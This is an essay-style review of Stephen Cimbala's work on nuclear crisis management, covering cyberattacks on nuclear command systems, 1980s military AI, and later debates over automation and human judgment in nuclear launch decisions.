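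Suppose one country has secretly disabled part of its rival's nuclear command system. It thinks it would win a confrontation, so it demands more. The rival thinks its deterrent still works, so it refuses. Each expects the other to give way, and the attacker can't correct the rival's mistake without losing its advantage. The two could go to war even if neither panics or misreads a message.

Gartzke and Lindsay discuss Cimbala by name and disagree with him about which kind of attack is more dangerous. He worries that leaders who see their networks failing might rush to strike. They accept that this could happen, but think such leaders might instead conclude that they had become weaker and offer a compromise. They are more afraid of an attack that the victim never notices. Both dangers could be real, but they are hard to reduce together, because better detection of secret attacks would also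 give leaders more of the alarming news that Cimbala feared they would mishandle.

### How serious is the danger?

Andrew Hu, a US Army lieutenant, is much less worried. *The Role of Cyber Conflict in Nuclear Deterrence* (Hu 2025) starts from the stability-instability paradox, the idea that countries able to destroy each other avoid a major war but feel freer to compete in smaller ways. Hu thinks cyber operations have replaced minor armed clashes, kill far fewer people, and stay well below the level at which nuclear deterrence matters. Hu also thinks a government would be as cautious about a cyberattack with serious physical effects as about a bombing, and that spying on a rival's networks might even help prevent war by giving each side a better idea of the other's strength.

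This describes ordinary times well, when nuclear powers hack one another constantly and do not go to war over it. Cimbala was writing about nuclear crises, which are much rarer. Hu also assumes that leaders act rationally, whereas the leaders Cimbala describes act on bad information, which can mislead a rational person too. An intrusion meant only for spying may look like preparation for an attack if the victim finds it in a nuclear command network during a crisis.

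Cimbala quoted a skeptic, the strategist Colin Gray, who wrote that cyberattacks seldom do much damage outside cyberspace and can't be compared with nuclear weapons. That is a fair warning against treating cyberattacks as weapons of mass destruction. But Cimbala's argument requires only that cyberattacks mislead the people who control the nuclear weapons, even if they destroy nothing.

It is less clear whether hackers could get into a nuclear command system at all. Lindsay (2019) wrote that the difficulty of gaining remote access and secret control "cannot be overstated", though he thought attempts could still cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis. In 2016 Cimbala quoted Blair's claim that investigators had found "glaring weaknesses" in the firewalls around American nuclear networks. He added in a note that one of the article's reviewers had called this "patently false". Outsiders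 can't settle the matter, because the details are secret.

No crisis has yet provided direct evidence for Cimbala's argument, which rests on reasoning and on older episodes, mostly from the Cold War. In 2022 he added two more. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which it practiced the release of nuclear weapons. Relations with Moscow were already very bad, and the Soviets responded with an unprecedented surge of surveillance. A US presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that American intelligence had underestimated the possibility that the Soviets really feared an attack. In January 1995 Russia's warning system detected a rocket that American and Norwegian scientists had launched to study the northern lights. President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase, the device for authorizing a launch, before he learned that no attack was under way.

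These episodes support Cimbala's claim that governments can mistake harmless events for threats, but they also count somewhat against him because nobody fired. In 1995 Russia's warning system could show officials within minutes that the rocket was not heading toward them. They might have been less patient if they had suspected that someone had tampered with the system.

### What he recommended

Cimbala wanted political and military leaders to practice regularly for such a crisis. He proposed fairly simple war games in which players have too little information, too little time and a distorted view of the enemy. He warned that other countries might misunderstand even these games. If a game explored what would happen when an adversary's systems also came under attack, the adversary might suspect that the players were preparing to attack it.

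He also suggested a hotline, or an encrypted digital link, between the American and Russian cyber commands. In *Nuclear Crisis Management in the Information Age*, a paper for the National Academies, he illustrated the need for one using a missile defense system that NATO and Russia might run together. In a crisis, each partner would have to decide whether to reassure the other about its defenses or to sabotage them while pretending to cooperate. A hotline would help most when a fault was accidental or caused by a third party, because both governments could truthfully deny responsibility. It would help much less if one of them had attacked the other, since the attacker would also deny responsibility.

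Cimbala did not call for a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems, and doubted that arms control would work well in this field. Governments would have to vouch for the hackers in their own countries, and he noted that Russia and China, among others, use civilian hackers for state purposes. Gartzke and Lindsay thought that governments should at least avoid making nuclear forces harder to assess. Even a narrow promise to leave nuclear command networks alone would be hard to verify, because inspectors looking for hidden malware would need access to some of a government's most secret systems.

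## Artificial intelligence in his work, from 1987 to the 2020s

Cimbala edited *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (1987) twelve years before he wrote about nuclear crises and information warfare. It is one of five collections that Penn State Brandywine lists for him in that year. Another was about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. Only catalogue records of the AI book have turned up, with no list of chapters or contributors and no reviews, so it is unclear what Cimbala thought of AI at the time.

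### What AI meant in 1987

To defense planners in the 1980s, AI mostly meant expert systems. Programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which a separate part of the program applied until it reached an answer. A program for identifying ships might have a rule that a vessel with a certain radar and a certain top speed was probably a frigate. People could read the rules and see how the program had reached its answer, which is much harder with today's AI. But the program was of little use in a situation the specialists had not thought of.

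The Pentagon paid for a good deal of this research. Its Strategic Computing program, which began in 1983, supported work on a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders run a battle.

SDI needed computers for a harder job, which planners called battle management. Soviet missiles would take about half an hour to reach the United States. In that time the computers would have to detect the launches, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether it had hit. People could not make all those decisions fast enough, and nobody could test the software against a real attack. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985 because he thought there would never be good reason to trust such software.

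The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a book on AI, weapons and arms control at about the same time, with contributors from six countries. Some hoped AI would help with disarmament as well as war. Allan Din described an expert system for nuclear arms control, and others wrote about using computers to check that countries were keeping their agreements. Paul Davis wrote about simulating nuclear strategy with rule-based programs, and Herbert Lin about the software for strategic defense.

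### The article with Korb

Cimbala returned to AI in an article with Lawrence Korb, the former Pentagon official whose objection to nuclear cruise missiles he had quoted in 2018. *Artificial intelligence*, written for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, begins with the calls for a temporary moratorium on AI research. It probably dates from 2023, since the best known of those calls, an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months, came out in March of that year.

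Cimbala and Korb reported that the calls arose from a fear that AI would improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They thought a machine equal or superior to the human mind could change how people understand both technology and humanity, but that there was "no surety as to whether or when" one would appear. They did not take a side on the moratorium in these opening remarks. They argued that armed forces had to prepare in the meantime, and would face at least seven challenges over the next few decades as the relationship between people and machines changed.

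The first challenge was education. In a passage that the security news site OODA Loop reprinted, Cimbala and Korb predicted "a near revolution" in the training of military professionals. Education was a natural first topic for Cimbala, who had taught for fifty years and visited war colleges many times. It was also a sensible one, because officers can't judge when to overrule a system unless they know how it fails.

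These are Cimbala's only known remarks on superintelligence. None have been found on misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

### Faster tools and poorer understanding

Cimbala and Lowther (2024), in *Nuclear Crisis Management for the Information Age*, called nuclear deterrence "at its core, an information operation". Each side uses missiles, speeches, exercises, leaks and lies to convince the other that it would lose too much by attacking. On this view, the software that sorts a government's incoming reports is also part of deterrence, because it affects what leaders believe.

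In the chapter, Cimbala and Lowther wrote about "digital decision tools" and technologies that shorten the time between finding a target and destroying it, though they did not discuss AI by name. They accepted that these technologies let commanders see more of the battlefield, but warned that the speed can make commanders worse at judging what a target is and leave them with less understanding of the consequences of hitting it.

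Suppose a program identifies a truck as a missile launcher within seconds. A commander in a conventional war wants that speed. But if the truck carries nuclear missiles, its owner may take the strike as the start of an attempt to destroy its whole nuclear force. Even a correct identification may therefore help start a nuclear war, unless somebody has time to check what kind of missile the truck carries.

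Cimbala and Lowther took their main argument about speed from Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command. Blair wrote that "rapid reaction is inherently unstable because it cuts short the learning time". The first reports of an attack are often vague or wrong, and a government that acts on them does so before later reports can correct them.

If software did two minutes of analysis in ten seconds, leaders would have almost two more minutes to think. But they would benefit only if they used that time to wait for better information. A military that expected faster analysis might plan for a faster launch, and an opponent that knew this might try to strike faster still.

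The other danger in the chapter is deception. American military writers group the aims of a cyberattack as five Ds: to deceive, degrade, deny, disrupt or destroy. Cimbala and Lowther thought deception the worst of these, and they expected Russia and China to attempt it as the United States replaces its analog nuclear command system with a digital one. An intruder might make the warning system show missiles that did not exist, or hide real ones. Leaders may trust such false data, whereas they would know if their network had gone dead.

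It is hard to say whether AI would make deception easier or harder. A program that combines data from satellites and radars might detect when one of them disagrees with the rest, but it might also let an intruder mislead everyone from a single place. Cimbala and Lowther did not discuss this, and their chapter would have been more useful if they had, because these are the tools they were worried about.

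Much of the chapter, including the requirements of crisis management, repeats what Cimbala had written alone since 1999, so he clearly holds those views. The emphasis on deception and on the new American command system may come more from Lowther, whose own guide to deterrence the two cited on the subject.

### Who gives the order

Lowther has gone much further than Cimbala in supporting automation. In 2019 he and Curtis McGiffin wrote that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* compares the idea to the "dead hand" of the Cold War, a system that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed the president and other top officials. Only a minority of experts are discussing such a system.

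The proposal addresses a problem Cimbala described in 1984, which is that an attack on command and control might leave nobody able to order retaliation. If an enemy knew that killing the president would not prevent a response, it would have less reason to try. But Cimbala did not write the proposal and is not known to have endorsed it. In the joint work discussed here, it appears only in a footnote about short warning times in *The Evolving Context for Deterrence* (2024), which Lowther and Cimbala wrote for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre.

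That article suggests a different remedy, a force that could survive an attack, so that leaders could find out whether it was nuclear before they responded. Lowther and Cimbala wrote that this might be the only workable answer to hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight. Leaders might have only a few minutes between detecting a launch and the warheads' arrival, and the time would be shortest in Europe, which is close to Russian bases. A country with a small arsenal might then feel it had to use its weapons or lose them.

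In their chapter of the same year, they quoted a warning from Paul Davis, who had contributed to SIPRI's book in the 1980s. Davis wrote that Soviet leaders had been so worried about losing their forces that they developed the means to launch on warning and to respond automatically, and that "such systems could be the source of accidental war". Lowther co-wrote both that chapter and the 2019 proposal. He could reconcile them by arguing that a dead hand would act only after nuclear weapons had exploded, whereas launch on warning depends on a prediction. The system would still have to establish with certainty, using networks under attack, that the explosions were real, that the president was dead and that nobody else was in charge.

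Cimbala's work on ending wars suggests a further objection. If a dead president's successors wanted to negotiate, they would have to reach the machine before it fired, through communications the attack had probably wrecked.

Governments have so far moved in the other direction. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, wrote for the Arms Control Association in 2025 that the agreement reflected a growing international consensus.

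The agreement deals with who gives the order, but Cimbala has written far more about what that person knows. A president with sole authority to launch still depends on the warning system for almost all the relevant information. If a program selects the reports that reach the president and estimates how likely an attack is, it can heavily influence the decision without making it. Cimbala's writing does not suggest that a decision is safe merely because a human makes it. The officers and politicians in his examples make most of their mistakes because they are hurried or misinformed.

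### Drones, missile defenses and arms races

Lowther and Cimbala listed eight challenges to deterrence in the NATO article, among them cyberattacks, threats to satellites, China's growing arsenal and political division at home. They discussed AI only in connection with drones. They expected that drones would soon be able to roam a battlefield and look for preprogrammed targets without a pilot in a nearby bunker. They thought replacing expensive manned aircraft with drones might help Russia more than NATO, because Russia can't match NATO's air force. But Ukraine had used fairly primitive drones to hit military targets hundreds of kilometers inside Russia, which might make future aggressors more cautious. They concluded that it was too early to tell whether drones would strengthen or weaken deterrence.

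They were more confident about competing with Russia in other weapons. They wanted NATO to acquire hypersonic missiles, better air, missile and space defenses, and a full range of nuclear forces. They cited as a precedent the American cruise missiles and Pershing II ballistic missiles that NATO deployed in Europe in the 1980s, which they believed had pushed Moscow to seek nuclear reductions.

In the chapter on crisis management, however, Cimbala and Lowther named the same deployments as a reason Soviet leaders were so afraid of a first strike in November 1983, when NATO held the Able Archer exercise. Both accounts can be true, since the treaty that removed the missiles came four years later. But if both are, the policy made an accidental war more likely before it succeeded. Lowther and Cimbala did not mention this risk when they recommended doing something similar again.

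They did recognize that missile defenses can set off an arms race. They wrote that if the United States had defended its missile silos during the Cold War, Soviet planners would have had to send four missiles against each silo instead of two. At four missiles per silo and one warhead per missile, an attack on the 420 American silos in Cimbala's 2017 calculation would take 1,680 warheads, more than New START allowed Russia to deploy in total.

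Cimbala returned to missile defense in 2025 as the sole author of an article in the journal *Comparative Strategy*. Penn State gives its title as *U.S. Strategic Posture Commission and the future of nuclear deterrence*, with the subtitle "Rising defenses, cognitive complexity". The commission, a bipartisan panel created by Congress, reported in 2023 that the United States had to prepare to deter Russia and China at the same time. Global Security Review, for which Cimbala still writes, ran a notice of the NATO article, but no piece by him about AI has been found there.

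### Lin and Horowitz

By 2025 many others were writing about AI and nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin (2025) reported that an internet search had found several hundred works on the subject since 2022. Lin, who had earlier written about strategic defense software for SIPRI, also proposed five commonsense principles for deciding where AI belongs in nuclear forces.

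Lin separates uses of AI by how much harm a mistake could do. He sees opportunities in planning and in predictive maintenance, where a program monitors the condition of equipment and estimates when a part will fail. A maintenance error might mean that a crew replaces a good part or a missile is out of service for a while, but an error in a program that looks for incoming missiles could help start a war. Lin therefore wants governments to prioritize avoiding catastrophe and keep human judgment in critical decisions.

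Cimbala has not drawn up a comparable list, which makes his cautions about digital tools harder to apply. They are clearly about warning and crisis decisions, and give no reason to keep AI out of repair work. He might be less comfortable than Lin with using AI in planning. He has often warned that plans and standing orders written in peacetime can trap leaders in a crisis, and a program that wrote more plans, in more detail, could make that problem worse. It could also ease the problem if leaders used it to find out what their own plans would do, and Lin does want AI to strengthen human oversight.

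The two men agree more closely about treaties. Lin thinks governments would struggle to verify an agreement to restrict AI, and so should also set limits for themselves. Cimbala and Lowther had similar doubts about arms control in cyberspace. Inspectors could count Pershing missiles, but a government can copy, hide or change a program in minutes.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes several ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. Machines might miscalculate or cause accidents, fighting might become too fast to control, and automation might remove the points at which people can stop a conflict from escalating. Horowitz thinks these dangers depend on how much time leaders have, how uncertain they are, and above all how confident a state is in its second-strike capability. The dangers may also change as armed forces learn more about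 what AI can do.

A government that expects to lose most of its missiles has a reason to automate its warning system and launch early, while one that is sure its missiles will survive can risk distrusting an alarming report from a person or a program. Cimbala's 2017 figures suggest that the pressure to automate and launch early would be stronger for Russia than for the United States, because Russia's peacetime retaliation depends so heavily on launching on warning. Russia would therefore benefit more from a faster warning system, but an error in that system would also do it more harm.

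This is close to Cimbala and Lowther's recommendation that NATO have a force that lets leaders wait. But Cimbala's work also points to a weakness in relying on confidence. Leaders with hundreds of missiles safely at sea may still panic if they stop trusting the information from their command system or fear that they will soon lose contact with the submarines. An attacker could create that fear without attacking the missiles.

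Experience may also help less than Horowitz hopes. Armed forces can learn where AI fails in maintenance, logistics and surveillance by using it every day, but they can't learn how it behaves in a nuclear crisis this way, because such crises are rare and each is different. Exercises can partly make up for this, but the people who design them have to guess what a real attack would look like, much as SDI's programmers did in the 1980s.
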